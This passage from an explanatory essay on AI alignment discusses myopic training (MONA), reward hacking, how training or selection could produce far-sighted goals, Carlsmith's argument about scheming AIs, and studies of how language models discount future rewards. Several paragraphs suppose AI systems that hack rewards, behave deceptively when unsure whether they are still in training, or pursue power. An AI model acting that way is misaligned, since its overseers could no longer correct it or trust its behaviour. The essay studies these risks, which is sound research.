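MONA may also make agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have taught a Go program to play move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. Filan disagreed about the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected MONA to reach well beyond human level on some tasks, because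 he often recognises a good research proposal that he could not have written.

A longer planning horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack its reward, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent planning one step ahead ends up with 91 units, while one planning two steps ahead ends up with −91. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still catch and correct most reward hacking.

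### A myopic objective need not produce a myopic agent

MONA controls what training rewards, but training could still produce an agent with longer-term aims. *Non-myopia stories* illustrates this with an AI that gets a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler aim than "collect stamps until midnight", and an AI with either aim may behave identically on every day of training. Training can correct the longer-term aim only if the two aims lead to different rewards.

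Selection among agents can favour longer-term aims. Suppose a hundred stamp collectors learn from their own rewards every 10 days, and every 50 days the developer replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. A collector that invests early to collect more later will do well, although its daily reward doesn't favour investment. David Krueger and colleagues (2020) found that adding selection of this kind sometimes made learners pursue later rewards, and that a simple learner sometimes cooperated with its later self even without selection. Developers who try many versions of a system and keep the best may weakly favour longer-term aims in the same way.

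When approval depends on expected future results, it can be hard to tell whether an agent cares about those results or only about approval. Suppose a programmer rates each new feature by how many users she expects it to bring. An agent that wants high ratings may learn to predict user numbers and choose features accordingly. *Non-myopia stories* counts this as a non-myopic goal, but the agent may care about users only because they affect its rating today. To test this, one could offer it a feature that would bring many users but get a bad rating from the programmer. An agent that cared only about its rating would reject the feature, while one that had come to care about users might accept it.

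A strictly myopic agent can still behave as if it cared about the future if it doesn't know which time step it is at. In a variant of the earlier button example, also from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing still gives an agent 1 unit now but takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. Suppose the agent assumes that earlier agents chose as it does, and gives probability p to being past step 1,000. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains whenever p is above 10%. Uncertainty about whether it is still in training might similarly lead a myopic agent to behave deceptively.

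These routes show that γ = 0 in the training objective doesn't guarantee a myopic agent, but not how often training would produce a far-sighted one. Of these routes, only selection and learning across episodes have direct experimental support, and it comes from very simple systems. Farquhar and colleagues themselves list an agent that plans for its own later selves among the risks that MONA doesn't exclude.

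### Do useful tasks need long-run aims?

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects developers to want their systems to have long-term aims. A company wants to be profitable next year, not just at the end of a conversation. Even a developer training a chatbot to be harmless usually cares about the long run, since the developer wants the chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb that will go off in ten years.

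He nevertheless thinks that much useful work doesn't require an agent with long-term aims. An AI can look for bugs, run short experiments or draft research papers while people judge its work over short periods. It may even help with a long project that people couldn't manage alone. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI that maximises only the immediate reward for each suggestion proposes one step at a time. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the billion.

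This is the same idea as non-myopic approval, and it is a reply to the claim that every long-run task needs an agent with a long-run objective. The plan extends over a year, but the AI has no reason of its own to protect the plan or itself for that long. Carlsmith adds that if the person is easily fooled, the likely result is a plan that looks good and fails, not one that helps the AI seize power.

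His reply works only for tasks that people can check. He grants that the most important safety work may be too hard for people to evaluate, that developers may lack the control to give an AI only short-term aims, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. He also accepts that a short-term system may lose out to one trained directly on long-run results, and thinks people may well train long-run systems anyway. So the objection is stronger as a prediction about what developers will do than as a claim about what a short-term system can do.

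### What language models choose when asked

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, as economists also ask people to do. GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward regardless of the amounts. GPT-4 weighed amount against delay, but with much higher discount rates than people. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense for future events, whereas a fixed discount factor would not vary with the language of the question.

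In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked newer models to choose between money now and more money later. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers better than an exponential curve, and the hyperbolic pattern became clearer as models grew more capable. One explanation is that more capable models reproduce human answers more faithfully, since they learn from text written by people who discount this way. As with people, these answers violate stationarity but don't show that a model would abandon its plans.

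The answers also don't reveal the discount factor used in a model's training. A reasoning model whose training gave every token full credit could still prefer $100 today, because its training reward did not depend on the money. Hua Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that language models stated with the actions they picked in related situations, and often found a mismatch, but those actions were also options in a written question. Neither Goli and Singh nor Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model that chose the later sum would also give up an early gain while carrying out a long task. An experimenter could test this by letting a model manage a budget over many steps, checking that it understood the later payoffs, and then changing only those payoffs to see whether its spending changed.
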